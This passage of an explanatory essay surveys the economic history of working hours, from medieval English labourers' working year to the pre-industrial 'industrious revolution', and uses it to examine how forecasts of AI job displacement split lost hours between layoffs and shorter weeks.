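# What the history of working hours implies for forecasts of AI job displacement

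## How working time is counted and what a displacement forecast predicts

Working time is the time that people spend producing goods and services, mostly for pay. Economic historians have reconstructed it from the thirteenth century onward, but they disagree about how much of each productivity gain became free time rather than consumption. Forecasters of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on employment also study working time. They estimate displacement, the loss of work to machines or software, usually measured in jobs.

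Productivity here means output per hour of work. When it rises, a society can have more goods, more free time, or some of each. The free time may come as a shorter work week for everyone or as joblessness for a few. A forecaster who expects AI to raise productivity therefore has to guess how people will divide the gain, and the main evidence is how they divided past gains.

### Jobs and hours

The amount of work that a country does in a week is the product of three numbers:

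total hours = adult population × share of adults with jobs × hours per worker

A town of 100 adults might have 60 who each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 2,400 hours. If new machines let the town make the same goods in 1,800 hours, all 60 workers could go down to 30 hours, or 15 could lose their jobs while the other 45 stay at 40 hours. Total hours fall by a quarter either way, but with layoffs a quarter of the workers lose their pay and the rest get no extra free time.

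Hours per adult is total hours worked divided by the number of adults, with or without jobs. In the town, it falls from 24 to 18 with either the shorter week or the layoffs. Hours per worker is total hours divided by the number of people with jobs, so it falls from 40 to 30 with the shorter week but stays at 40 with the layoffs. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) estimates that 59 per cent of people aged 15 and over worldwide have jobs and that they work 43 hours a week on average, or about 25 hours per adult.

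The two measures can diverge in the same country for more than a century. Americans with jobs outside farming worked roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1900 and 1,700 in 2019, according to a chart in CORE Econ's *Explaining our working hours*, part of a free economics textbook. But Gethin and Saez find that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same today. The populations differ somewhat, but most of the divergence arose because men cut their hours while women took paid jobs.

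Bick, Blandin and Fuchs-Schündeln, in *Reassessing Economic Constraints*, found a similar pattern between the late 1990s and the late 2010s in 18 European countries and the United States. Hours per worker fell in all 19 countries, by 9.2 per cent on average, while the share of adults with jobs rose by 4.9 per cent. Hours per adult fell by 4.7 per cent. They suggest that having any job at all became easier, for instance because hours became more flexible, and that this drew in mothers of young children and older people, who tend to want short weeks. A perfect forecast of employment made in 1998 would have shown the rise in employment but not the fall in hours per adult.

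### What counts as work

For most of history, the most useful measure of working time is hours per year. Annual hours are the number of days worked times the hours per day, so 2,000 hours might be 250 days of eight hours or 200 days of ten. If a source gives only days, a historian has to assume the length of the day, and an error of one hour in a ten-hour day changes the annual total by a tenth.

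Modern statisticians also have to choose which hours to count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with paid hours, subtracts paid leave and adds work off the clock, according to the notes to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It also includes the self-employed and unpaid members of family businesses. Bick and colleagues instead use surveys of how long people worked in a particular week, and anyone on holiday that week is counted as working zero hours. An extra week of paid holiday lowers both measures but would not change a count of paid hours.

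Gethin and Saez follow the international convention for unpaid work. It includes farm work, because the crops count as economic output, but excludes cooking, cleaning and care at home. When a woman leaves housework for a 35-hour job, measured hours per adult rise as if she had previously done no work. If American women gave up housework as they took jobs, total work could have fallen since 1900 even though measured hours per adult stayed flat, but figures for paid hours can't show whether it did.

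The economic historian Robert Fogel used a much wider count, which CORE Econ reproduces. He counted work over a whole lifetime, including housework and commuting, and compared it with leisure, the time left after work, sleep, meals and washing. Lifetime leisure was about a quarter of lifetime work in 1880 but exceeded it by 1995. Part of that change comes from people starting work later and living longer after they stop, neither of which affects the average workweek of employed people.

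### How a pay rise changes hours

A worker earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, or $800. If her hourly pay doubles, she could keep her hours and buy twice as many goods, or work 20 hours and buy the same goods as before. Most people would probably choose something in between, and how many hours they choose depends on two opposing forces.

The income effect is people's tendency to work less as they get richer, because they can afford more free time. The substitution effect is their tendency to work more when hourly pay rises, because each hour off means more lost earnings. CORE Econ's *Hours of work and technological progress* illustrates both with an invented worker, Karim, whose pay rises from €30 to €45 an hour. He shortens his seven-hour day by 20 minutes and takes home €300 instead of €210, so the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. In these terms, Keynes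 was counting on a far stronger income effect than Karim's when he predicted in 1930 that the working week would fall to fifteen hours within a century.

Economists express the balance of the two effects as an hours elasticity, the percentage change in hours that goes with a one per cent rise in productivity. If pay keeps up with productivity, the worker whose pay doubled has these choices, among others:

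| Hours per week after pay doubles | Weekly pay | Hours elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | $1,760 | +0.14 |
| 40 | $1,600 | 0 |
| 36 | $1,440 | −0.15 |
| 30 | $1,200 | −0.42 |
| 20 | $800 | −1 |

(For a change as large as a doubling, the elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old hours, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old pay.)

The 36-hour row has some evidence behind it. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018), in *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income*, compared countries at different levels of productivity and found an elasticity of −0.15 for hours per adult. Adults in their low-income countries worked 28.5 hours a week, against 19.0 in high-income ones. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, write the same idea as a rule for change over time:

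hours next period ÷ hours this period = γ^(−ν)

Here γ is the factor by which productivity grows (1.02 for growth of 2 per cent) and ν is the elasticity with its sign reversed. In a VoxEU column, Boppart and Krusell put the long-run fall in hours per head in a set of rich countries at about 0.45 per cent a year. With productivity growing at 2 per cent, that would make ν about 0.23. Economists usually build macroeconomic models so that the two effects cancel exactly, which sets the elasticity at zero, because American hours per person of working age showed no trend after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell argue against this practice and think post-war America was the exception.

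The theory gives a forecaster little help in judging how far to trust such a number. CORE Econ explains rising hours in Britain before 1870 by a dominant substitution effect and falling hours in the twentieth century by a dominant income effect, and it infers workers' preferences from the hours they actually worked. An account like that can fit any outcome once the outcome is known. It also treats hours as the worker's choice, even though many jobs have fixed weekly hours.

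The cross-country estimate has its own problems. Output per hour is calculated by dividing by hours, so if one survey supplies both figures, a country that overstates its hours will look less productive than it is. This error alone produces a negative elasticity. The data on poor countries also conflict. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a digest of Gethin and Saez's research, gives 23 hours per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income ones and 20 in rich ones. A single elasticity is a poor description of hours that rise and then fall with income.

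Gethin and Saez go further and deny that income drives hours down. Once they account for schooling and pensions, national income no longer predicts how much the young and the old work, and they find no decline in hours with development among people of prime working age. If they are right, an elasticity of −0.15 mostly reflects governments building schools, paying pensions and limiting the working week as their countries grew richer. It would apply to an economy with advanced AI only if governments did something comparable again.

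### When pay lags behind productivity

The worker in the example got the whole benefit of a doubling in productivity, but this isn't guaranteed. According to CORE Econ, wages rise with productivity provided workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

The usual way to check whether pay has kept up with productivity is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. For a single firm, it is hourly pay divided by the value of output per hour. Suppose a worker paid $20 an hour produces $40 worth of goods in that time, a labour share of 50 per cent. If her productivity and pay both double, the share stays at 50 per cent. If her productivity doubles but her pay stays at $20, the share falls to 25 per cent, and she can afford no more free time than before. The extra income goes to the firm's owners, so the income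 effect applies to their hours, which barely affect the total.

The United States saw a mild version of this in 2026. In the third quarter, the labour share in US business outside farming was 53.0 per cent, according to the BLS, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Productivity had grown by 2.1 per cent over the year and real hourly pay by 1.0 per cent. The gap between those growth rates does not equal the change in the share, because the BLS adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what businesses produce. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Axios, 2026) links the decline to workers' loss of bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers scrambled for a while to hire.

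### What the forecasts predict

In the best-known displacement forecast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent, as Fortune (2026) recounts. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had so far caused no material rise in American unemployment. Both statements refer to unemployment, which counts people without jobs who are looking for one. Other forecasts use the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of economists that uses this rate, and gives no figure for hours per worker. The choice of measure matters because a laid-off worker who stops looking for work no longer counts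 as unemployed but does lower the participation rate.

Official economists have long tended to count people rather than hours. Bick and colleagues found 79 mentions of employment, unemployment or participation in the European Central Bank's 2019 projections for the euro area, and four of hours worked.

Researchers who measure work in hours must still decide how much of a fall in hours means lost jobs and how much means shorter weeks. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model AI's effect on the hours that firms hire. In their simulation, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts those hours by 4.6 per cent, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a per cent. They note that different combinations of workers and hours per worker can supply the same total. Among 1,000 people on a 40-hour week, a 4.6 per cent cut could mean 46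 lost jobs, or a week about an hour and 50 minutes shorter for everyone.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask whether employment data exclude the possibility that all the working time saved by generative AI has turned into lower employment. American workers report that it saves them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their working hours, or 34 to 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Full conversion of this time would mean a response of 0.36 on Meng and Chen's scale, which measures the fall in employment per unit of working time spent with AI. Their re-estimate of one prominent comparison allows values up to 0.39. Studies that find no clear job losses are therefore compatible with both full conversion and none, because AI use is still too limited for the data to distinguish between them.

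A fall in employment could be voluntary. Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Future*, expect people to want less work as productivity grows, but note that jobs can't be freely split into shorter ones. A smaller share of people may therefore work, instead of everyone working fewer hours. A forecast of lower participation is consistent with both this voluntary decline and mass layoffs, which would affect people very differently.

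One of the few forecasts to include the working week comes from Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's predictions. On 5 December 2026, the median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* were that US employment would be 2.2 per cent lower in 2035 than in 2025 and that the average working week would be 36.5 hours. The starting point for the week was about 38 hours, according to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Multiplying medians from separate questions gives only a rough estimate, but it implies that total hours would fall by about 6 per cent. Nearly two thirds of that fall would come from shorter weeks, which the employment forecast doesn't count. The forecasters are very uncertain about weekly hours. The middle half of their pooled distribution runs from 31.6 to 38.8, and the first round had pointed to 34. Some also expect "dark leisure", in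 which people use AI to finish early but stay at their desks and do something else, so that recorded hours barely change.

Turning a productivity forecast into a jobs forecast requires knowing how much total hours will fall and how that fall will be split between shorter weeks and fewer workers. The historical question is whether the fall in hours or the split followed a stable enough pattern during earlier productivity gains to be useful in a forecast, and whether that pattern depended on rising pay.

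## The medieval working year and the claim of 150 days

The earliest evidence on how people divided a rise in pay between goods and free time comes from medieval England. The Black Death killed almost half the population in 1348–50, and by the 1370s a farm labourer's daily wage bought more than twice as much as it had at the start of the century. If labourers took most of that gain as free time, the income effect was once very strong. The popular claim that medieval peasants worked only 150 days a year makes this sound plausible.

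### Where the 150 days came from

The claim goes back to *The Overworked American*, a book from the early 1990s. Its author, Juliet Schor, in *Pre-industrial workers had a shorter workweek than today's*, an extract from the book, argues that capitalism lengthened working time, which peaked in the mid-nineteenth century at more than 3,000 hours a year. For earlier centuries the extract offers several figures:

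| Group in England | Days per year | Hours per day | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peasant men, 13th century | 135 | 12 | 1,620 |
| Casual labourers, 14th century | 120 | 12 | 1,440 |
| Miners who also farmed, 1400–1600 | 180 | 11 | 1,980 |
| Average medieval labourer | about 243 | 9.5 | 2,309 |

The last row is Schor's own estimate, which is 360 hours higher than her figure for an American worker in 1987. The popular version of the claim relies on the rows with lower figures.

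The 150 days come from an unpublished 1986 paper by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Schor describes this as the most that a whole thirteenth-century peasant family worked *on its own land*. (The 135 days in the table are the man's share.) The 150 days leave out any days the family worked for wages or for the lord of the manor. The 120 days come from a 1930s article by Nora Kenyon, whom Schor cites as Nora Ritchie, about labourers in late fourteenth-century Essex. Many labourers then refused to take work by the year and hired themselves out by the day. According to Schor, they needed only about 120 days to earn their customary income.

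The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb* (2025), objects that Schor omits Kenyon's further suggestion of a normal working year of 308 days. Devereaux suspects that Schor also picked the lowest number from Clark's paper, but he could not obtain the paper to check.

Clark's later work points to a much longer year. Clark (2017), in *Growth or stagnation*, tested whether a very short medieval working year was possible and, by Devereaux's account, arrived at 250 to 300 days. Clark and McComb (2021), in *Before the Dawn*, give at least 200 to 250 days. The fact-checking site Snopes examined the 150-day claim in August 2024 but did not settle it. CIMPLE, a database of fact checks, lists its rating as "uncertain".

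### Dividing a year's pay by a day's pay

Medieval records rarely give the number of days a labourer worked in a year. Historians of wages have often assumed 250, the equivalent of a modern five-day week with two weeks' holiday. In *Unreal wages*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) try to infer the number from pay. They estimate implied days, the number of days a labourer on a daily wage would have needed to work to earn as much as a servant hired by the year.

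They first collected records of 6,800 payments to men on annual contracts between 1260 and 1850, mostly in the midlands and the south of England. They left out London, managers and men with specialist training. They then adjusted for differences between regions and types of job, so that a decade with unusually many northern servants, for example, would not distort the series.

Annual servants usually got board and lodging as well as cash, but few records give its value. Humphries and Weisdorf therefore priced a fixed basket of goods devised by the economic historian Robert Allen. The basket provides 2,500 calories a day and includes 234 kg of bread, 26 kg of meat and 182 litres of beer a year, plus cloth, candles, fuel and an allowance for rent. They added its cost to the cash wage to get the servant's annual income, then divided that by a farm labourer's day wage, from a series by Clark,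 to get the implied number of working days in the year.

In the 1440s, for instance, a servant earned 189 pence a year in cash. The basket cost 0.66 pence a day, or about 240 pence a year, so the servant's full income was 429 pence. A day labourer earned 3.73 pence a day and could match that income in 115 days.

| Decade | Cash (pence) | Basket (pence) | Annual income (pence) | Day wage (pence) | Implied days |
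|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–10 | 53 | 222 | 275 | 1.32 | 208 |
| 1370–80 | 78 | 237 | 315 | 3.14 | 100 |
| 1440–50 | 189 | 240 | 429 | 3.73 | 115 |
| 1500–10 | 230 | 244 | 474 | 3.38 | 140 |
| 1800–10 | 4,171 | 2,237 | 6,408 | 20.02 | 320 |

Humphries and Weisdorf summarize their result as a rise in the working year from under 150 days in the medieval period to well over 300 in the industrial revolution. Their data support the figure of under 150 days only from the 1340s to the 1510s. For the decades before the 1340s, they imply a working year of about 160 to 210 days.

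Misvaluing the basket could distort the estimates, since it makes up more than half of the servant's income in the 1440s and four fifths in 1300–10. But Humphries and Weisdorf also found some records that put a value on the grain or board. Dividing those incomes by the day wage gives roughly 110 to 150 days for the century after the plague, which is not far from the main estimates.

The implied working year is a servant's annual income divided by the day wage. Between 1300–10 and the 1370s, annual income rose by only 15 per cent while the day wage rose by 138 per cent, so the implied year fell by about half. Either day labourers were working far fewer days, or servants were missing out on the rise in day wages.

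### Did servants and day labourers earn the same?

Humphries and Weisdorf mostly assume that annual servants earned as much as day labourers for the same amount of work. They borrow the reasoning from a 1998 article by Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf. If men could move freely between annual and daily contracts, servants who earned less would have quit to become day labourers until employers raised annual pay. By the same reasoning, no employer could have made an annual servant work more days than a day labourer.

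For the working year to have been 250 days in the 1440s, a labourer paid 3.73 pence a day would have had to earn about 930 pence a year, or 2.2 times a servant's income. Humphries and Weisdorf consider a much smaller gap. They suppose that day labourers earned 5 per cent more per year than servants before the plague and 25 per cent more just after it, partly as compensation for the risk of finding no work. With these percentages, which they describe as educated guesses, the working year just after the plague comes to between 130 and 140 days.

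Farm servants' pay suggests that the gap could have been larger. In *The Commercialization of Labour Markets*, Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2025) used the accounts of lords' farms to work out servants' weekly earnings around 1300 and 1400. Harvest workers' cash pay quadrupled, from 3 to 12 pence a week. Ploughmen, carters and shepherds, who made up much of the permanent staff, got only modest increases. Custom set a large part of their pay. At Hinderclay in Suffolk, ploughmen received the same two thirds of a bushel of grain a week for almost the whole fourteenth century, while their cash pay rose from 0.8 to 1.5 pence.

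A ploughman might have accepted this because a fixed amount of grain protected his family when prices rose. Parliament's labour laws after the plague also pushed workers towards annual contracts. Either way, the market that drove up day wages had little effect on his pay.

Permanent staff also spent most of the year in their jobs, an average of 316 days around 1300 and 352 around 1400, according to Claridge and colleagues. These figures probably measure length of employment rather than days worked, since 352 working days would leave only 13 days off, Sundays included. Still, it seems very unlikely that a lord would employ a ploughman for 50 weeks and get only 115 days of work from him. If the ploughman worked 250 days, he earned less than half as much per day as a casual labourer, and the assumption that they received the same daily pay is wrong.

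The historian David Farmer, however, suggested that many of these servants did not work full-time for their employers because they had their own land to farm. Their low pay would then have been for less than a full year's work. But farming their own land was work too, so his suggestion supports only the claim that their year of *paid* work was short.

One ploughman's illness allows a rough comparison of annual and daily pay. The historians Brown and Owen describe a ploughman at Battle Abbey in Sussex who was ill for 84 days in 1420–21, in *Medieval peasants enjoyed a surprising range of sick, annual and bereavement leave*. The abbey paid a substitute 14 shillings (168 pence), which is 14 pence a week if he covered the whole absence. In Humphries and Weisdorf's data for the 1420s, an annual servant made about 8.5 pence a week, including his keep, and a day labourer with six days' work made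 about 21.5 pence.

The substitute's pay was in between. At his rate, a man would have needed about 190 days to match a servant's yearly income, against 123 at the full day wage. This is a single case, and 190 is too high if the abbey also fed the substitute, but it suggests that a labourer couldn't expect the full day wage for months on end.

### Evidence for a longer year

Clark and McComb tested the short year differently, by looking at the cost of food. Some employers fed their workers and paid them less in cash. If a carpenter earned 4 pence without food and 2.5 pence with it, a day's food was worth 1.5 pence, or 38 per cent of the wage. A man who works 100 days a year must buy 3.65 days' food with each day's pay, so a day's food can cost at most 27 per cent of the wage, even if he buys nothing else.

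In 1834, when labourers worked 300 days or more a year, food was worth 40 per cent of the day wage. From this, Clark and McComb calculate that if labourers worked 100 to 150 days a year, food would be worth only 15 to 20 per cent of the day wage. It actually averaged 41 per cent in 1350–1602.

The test assumes that people ate as well on their days off as they did when an employer fed them. In the early fifteenth century a day's food at work was worth about 1.2 pence, nearly double the daily cost of Humphries and Weisdorf's entire basket. Employers may have been generous on working days, but skeletons also suggest a rich diet. Clark and McComb compiled measurements of nitrogen isotopes, which indicate how much meat, fish and dairy a person ate, and most of the late medieval bones have levels at or above those in rich countries today. The food evidence is strong against a 100-day year for people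 who lived entirely on wages. It is much weaker for people with land, who could keep animals and eat meat without earning wages.

Clark and McComb also point to craftsmen at York Minster, who earned an average of 149 shillings in 1415. At the usual 6 pence a day, that is about 297 days' work. Humphries and Weisdorf also divide annual pay by a day wage, which gives 120 days for farm servants in that decade. A cathedral offered steadier work than most employers, so the craftsmen's year was probably longer than average. But the contrast also fits the idea that custom held down farm servants' pay.

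Their last argument is about farm income. The value of a farm's output must equal what goes to landowners, the Church (as tithe), the owners of animals and equipment, and the people who did the work. Using Humphries and Weisdorf's day counts for 1270–1450, Clark and McComb find that labour received 21 per cent of output, about half its nineteenth-century share, and that 27 per cent is unaccounted for. More days of work would fill the gap. The figures for rent and capital are uncertain, but Clark and McComb doubt that errors in them could explain the gap. Unlike the pay comparisons, this argument covers all farm labour, including a family's work on its own holding.

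Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018) defend the shorter year in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, partly by using Clark's own numbers. Clark estimated that farming needed about 29 days of harvest work per man and 3 to 3.5 days of other work for each harvest day, which adds up to only 116 to 131 days. However, the 29 days are an average for 1770–1861, and Broadberry and colleagues cite estimates of 258 working days a year in 1760 and 333 in 1830. The sum must therefore leave out a great deal of work, so it can't show that the medieval year was short.

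They also cite the historian Ian Blanchard's figure of 165 days in 1433, rising to about 260 by the end of the sixteenth century. Blanchard studied miners, and Schor's figure of 180 days for miners who also farmed comes from the same article. A mine's records probably would not cover the days these men spent in their own fields.

Humphries and Weisdorf cite the best direct evidence for a short year, accounts from 1361–62 in which men received a full year's salary for at most 21 weeks of work. That is 105 to 126 days, at five or six days a week. Some employers evidently had to accept such terms in the years after the plague. What the men did for the other 31 weeks is unknown.

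### Holy days and sickness

Devereaux estimates working days from the calendar instead of from pay. The Roman writer Columella allowed 45 days a year for holidays and bad weather and 30 days of rest after sowing, which leaves 290 working days. For medieval peasants, Devereaux subtracts Sundays and about 45 feast days and gets roughly 270. At ten hours a day, Devereaux estimates, a peasant worked 2,500 to 3,000 hours a year, compared with 2,080 for an American who works eight hours on 260 days.

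The number of working days in Columella's calendar is better read as an upper limit on how many days people worked. He was advising the owners of large estates, who wanted to keep slaves and hired men busy. The calendar gives the days on which people could work, and a labourer with little land and no employer might have had nothing to do on many of them.

Schor's estimate that holidays took up about a third of the year, or some 120 days, seems high. Brown and Owen found that manors belonging to Ramsey Abbey, in the east of England, observed anywhere from a handful of feast days to about 30. Even 30 feasts and 52 Sundays would leave 283 days for work. Some people also worked on feast days, often on their own land or for extra wages, and church courts fined people for it.

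Tenants of Ramsey Abbey could take up to a year and a day of sick leave, though a fortnight or a month was more usual elsewhere, and tenants at Wisbech in Cambridgeshire got none. This leave applied only to labour services, the unpaid work that unfree tenants owed their lord in place of rent, typically for one to three days a week, so sick tenants still had to get their own fields ploughed.

Some of the low day counts may also come from counting only labour services, the work that tenants owed their lords. When a tenant called Richard Colleson was ill for the whole of 1347–48, he missed 156 "works", or three a week. That was only the work he owed the abbey, not all the work he would normally have done in a year. Schor's figure of 175 days for "servile laborers", which comes from manorial records, may have the same problem. According to Schor, lords also often counted a full day as two works.

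### How long people worked, and what they did with the rest

Devereaux's model of a farming household shows how 150 days could be right for growing crops but too low for the household's total work. A man and his 14-year-old son can supply 435 days of labour a year, counting the boy as half a man. They would need about 30 acres of wheat, barley and beans to use all of it, far more than most peasants had. At the same rate, a holding of ten or eleven acres would take about 150 days. These are Roman work rates, so the match with Clark's old figure is only suggestive. The model also leaves out mending tools and buildings, as well as cooking, cleaning, making cloth and carrying water, most of which women did.

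A defensible range for an adult man's working year is 200 to 290 days, counting wage work, work on his own land and labour for a lord. The low end is Clark and McComb's minimum, and the high end is Devereaux's calendar. If one number is needed, 250 is reasonable. Schor cites records of masons and other craftsmen that imply an average day of about nine hours, excluding meals. A 250-day year would then be 2,250 hours, or 2,500 with Devereaux's ten-hour day. Either total is probably more than a full-time American works now, though a 200-day year would be close to the American one.

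Paid work alone is much harder to estimate. For casual labourers after the plague, the evidence is consistent with anything from 100 to 200 days a year. There is no comparable range for women, because Humphries and Weisdorf's series covers only men.

A short year of paid work probably meant different things before and after the plague. In 1300–10, 208 days' wages bought only 1.2 of Allen's baskets, enough for one adult and very little for a family. EconoFact's *Do current Americans work four times as many days per year* (2026) cites an estimate that a male farm worker at that time needed 300 days' pay to support his family. A landless father who worked 208 days was therefore more likely to be short of work than to be choosing leisure. People with a few acres were not much better off, because they had too little land to keep them busy.

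By the 1440s, 115 days' wages bought 1.8 baskets, and a labourer could afford to stop working. The historian Christopher Dyer thought many worked only until they had met a target for cash or goods. Claridge and colleagues also think some labourers may have put leisure ahead of extra work outside the harvest. But by Clark and McComb's estimate, farmland per male worker had roughly doubled, from about 20 acres to almost 40, which gave many families more land of their own to look after. The days without paid work were therefore a mix of free time and unpaid farm work, and historians can't separate the two using the surviving pay records.

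This uncertainty also affects the hours elasticity. Day wages bought about 2.6 times as much in the 1440s as in 1300–10. If the working year fell from 208 to 115 days, the elasticity was about −0.6, four times as strong as the −0.15 found across countries today. If the year stayed at 250 days, it was zero. The estimate of −0.6 is also biased, because the implied number of days is servants' annual pay divided by the day wage. Whenever day wages rise faster than servants' pay, the working year appears to shrink, even if people work the same number of days. The decades after the Black Death therefore don't give forecasters proof that people take large pay rises as free time.

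## Longer working years before the factories, 1540 to 1750

If medieval labourers stopped work after about 115 days a year, their descendants gave up a great deal of free time. By 1850 English manual workers typically worked about 300 days a year. Some of the increase may have come before the factories. Historians suggest that people may have worked more because they wanted more goods, or because a day's pay bought less and they had to work longer to live as they had before.

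### New goods and busier households

The economic historian Jan de Vries (1994) argued that people worked longer because they wanted more goods. He called this change an "industrious revolution", a term the Japanese historian Akira Hayami had coined for Japan.

The thesis is an answer to a puzzle about seventeenth-century England. Wages barely rose, yet people left more possessions when they died. Clark (2001), in *The Industrious Revolution?*, describes the evidence from probate inventories, which list a dead person's belongings. Between about 1675 and 1725, a growing number of families owned books, earthenware, mirrors, and knives and forks. De Vries reasons that if a day's pay had hardly changed, families must have been doing more paid work. (Falling prices for such goods could have had the same result.)

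A family that spins, brews and sews for itself has limited use for money. Once shops sell tea, sugar, clocks and ready-made cloth, the mother can spin for a merchant and buy things she used to make or had never owned. She also gets more done by specializing. De Vries (2011), in *The modern consumer, the household and the market*, points out that the expense and risk of depending on the market kept most societies from making this change. He thinks the change first happened on a large scale in north-western Europe and colonial North America during the long eighteenth century, before the new factories.

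The income and substitution effects describe how someone with fixed wants responds to a change in pay. In de Vries's account, people's wants change, so they work more even at the same pay. He quotes the economist James Steuart, who wrote in 1767 that people had once laboured as slaves to others and now laboured as "slaves to their own wants".

The thesis combines a loss of leisure with a shift from unpaid work at home to paid work. Only the loss of leisure means that people worked more in total.

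### What a family's basket cost in days

Allen and Weisdorf, in *Was there an 'Industrious Revolution' before the Industrial Revolution?*, test the thesis by asking how many days a man had to work to support a family at a fixed standard of living:

days needed = yearly cost of the family's basket ÷ day wage

Allen and Weisdorf use a version of the basket that Humphries and Weisdorf priced, with 182 kg of bread a year for each adult instead of 234. They add 5 per cent for rent and assume that everything costs 20 per cent more in London. Their family has two adults, with the father as the only earner, and two and a half children who each eat half as much as an adult, so it needs 3.25 baskets. In 1600 a London builder earned about 12 pence a day and had to work about 275 days to cover the family's yearly costs, so those costs were roughly 3,300 pence.

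Unlike Humphries and Weisdorf's implied days, the number of days' work needed to buy the basket doesn't depend on servants' pay. It is the inverse of what a day's pay could buy, so it doubles when a day's pay buys half as much, whether or not anyone works longer. It is therefore compared with independent estimates of days worked. The basket contains no tea, sugar or other novelties, so a man who worked many more days than he needed had money left over for them.

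| Date | Days needed, farm worker | Days needed, London builder | Independent estimates of days worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1536 | 180 | similar to farm worker | 180 (Somerset miners) |
| 1600–16 | 305 (in 1616) | 275 (in 1600) | 266 (1600–49) |
| 1750 | 250 | 140 | 286 (1700–32) |

A farm worker needed about 160 days' pay in 1500 to buy what took 305 days' pay by 1616, so a day's pay lost almost half its purchasing power. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the long fall in English wages after 1450 to the population's recovery from the plague. With more people working the same land and no growth in productivity before 1600, each extra worker added less output. By 1630 both wages and the supply of labour were almost back to their 1300 levels.

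Allen and Weisdorf conclude that farm workers worked longer out of hardship. In their view, these workers aimed for a fixed standard of living, so they worked fewer days a year when pay was high and more when it was low, an hours elasticity of −1. A father who was the only earner would have needed to work 305 days a year, more than the independent estimate of 266, but his family could have made up the difference. If his wife and children earned a fifth of the income, he needed only 244 days.

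The hardship explanation works best for the period before 1616. Over the next century, the number of days a farm worker needed to work fell modestly, while the estimated number of days worked rose. By 1750 even farm workers may have had a little money to spare. De Vries's thesis is mainly about this later period.

London builders did much better. In 1750 they needed to work half as many days to buy basic goods as in 1600. If they worked as long as the independent estimates suggest, they could have spent about half their pay on extras. Allen and Weisdorf see great scope here for a consumer revolution.

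### The end of 49 holy days

In 1536, as part of the Reformation, the English authorities abolished 49 holy days. By 1561 the official calendar had 27 left besides Sundays, according to *Rhythms of Work* (Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues, 2025). That allowed up to 286 working days a year. If everyone had still observed the 49 abolished days, and none had fallen on a Sunday, the limit would have been about 237.

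Allen and Weisdorf find it remarkable that the reform came just as farm workers began to need many more days of work, and suggest it may have been meant to let the poor keep up their consumption. But in 1536 a farm worker needed to work only about 180 days a year, which the old calendar already allowed. The reform could have mattered more around 1600, when 237 days would no longer have been enough.

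Its effect also depends on how many feasts people had actually kept. The manors of Ramsey Abbey had observed at most about 30 in the Middle Ages, so some of the 49 may already have been ordinary working days. Denmark made a similar cut in 1539, from around 50 holidays to 16. People protested across the country, which suggests that Danes, at least, had been taking those days off.

### Where the day counts come from

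Allen and Weisdorf's conclusions depend on the independent estimates, none of which is a direct count for the years before 1750. The figures for the Somerset miners assume 135 days of farm work a year and add a share of another 130 days for mining, so the total always falls between 135 and 265. Its rise between 1433 and 1598 comes entirely from the mining days.

The later estimates come from Clark and Van Der Werf (1998), in *Work in Progress?*. Clark's chapter on the same subject shows that these estimates are also implied days, calculated by dividing annual pay by a day wage, as Humphries and Weisdorf later did. For 1560 to 1732, the pay rates come from wage assessments, in which local magistrates set the legal maximum for each kind of work.

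| Period | Number of assessments | Implied days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–99 | 17 | 257 | 4.8 |
| 1600–49 | 12 | 266 | 5.9 |
| 1650–99 | 16 | 276 | 6.5 |
| 1700–32 | 3 | 286 | 13.7 |

The steady rise looks like a modest industrious revolution, but the last figure is based on only three assessments. The increase of 20 days since 1600–49 has a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. Employers and workers may also have agreed on rates that differed from the legal maximum.

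Clark found a few actual counts of days worked in farm and household accounts. Four regular workers on an estate in Bedford averaged 291.5 days in 1647–48. Thomas Watson, a Cambridge labourer, worked 296.5 days in 1705–06, and five men on a Northampton estate worked between 264 and 300 days in 1727–28. These men already worked close to the nineteenth-century norm for the year, but a farmer's regular workers probably worked more days than most labourers.

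People could also have worked longer or harder each day. Clark checks this using threshing grain and sawing wood, two tasks that changed little over the centuries. Some employers paid for these by the day and others by the amount done. If a thresher could earn 6 pence a day or 1.5 pence a bushel, he presumably threshed about four bushels a day. Clark finds no increase in the amount threshed per day between 1267 and 1850. Sawyers cut nearly 40 per cent more per day in 1475 than in 1425, perhaps because of better saws, but their output then stayed flat until the late eighteenth century. Neither task shows any sign of greater daily effort in the period that matters for de Vries.

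De Vries emphasises the work of wives and children, which seldom appears in farm accounts. Clark estimates that they earned only about 8 per cent of all labour income in 1851, so even if none of them had worked for pay before 1700, their entry into paid work could have added little to the total by then. But 1851 is a century after this period ends, and their share could have been higher in between.

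Clark and Van Der Werf concluded that the existence of an industrious revolution before industrialization was "at best an open question". The evidence suggests that there was no large change after 1600 for men in regular farm work, but there is much less evidence about people without regular work.

### Work that stopped and started

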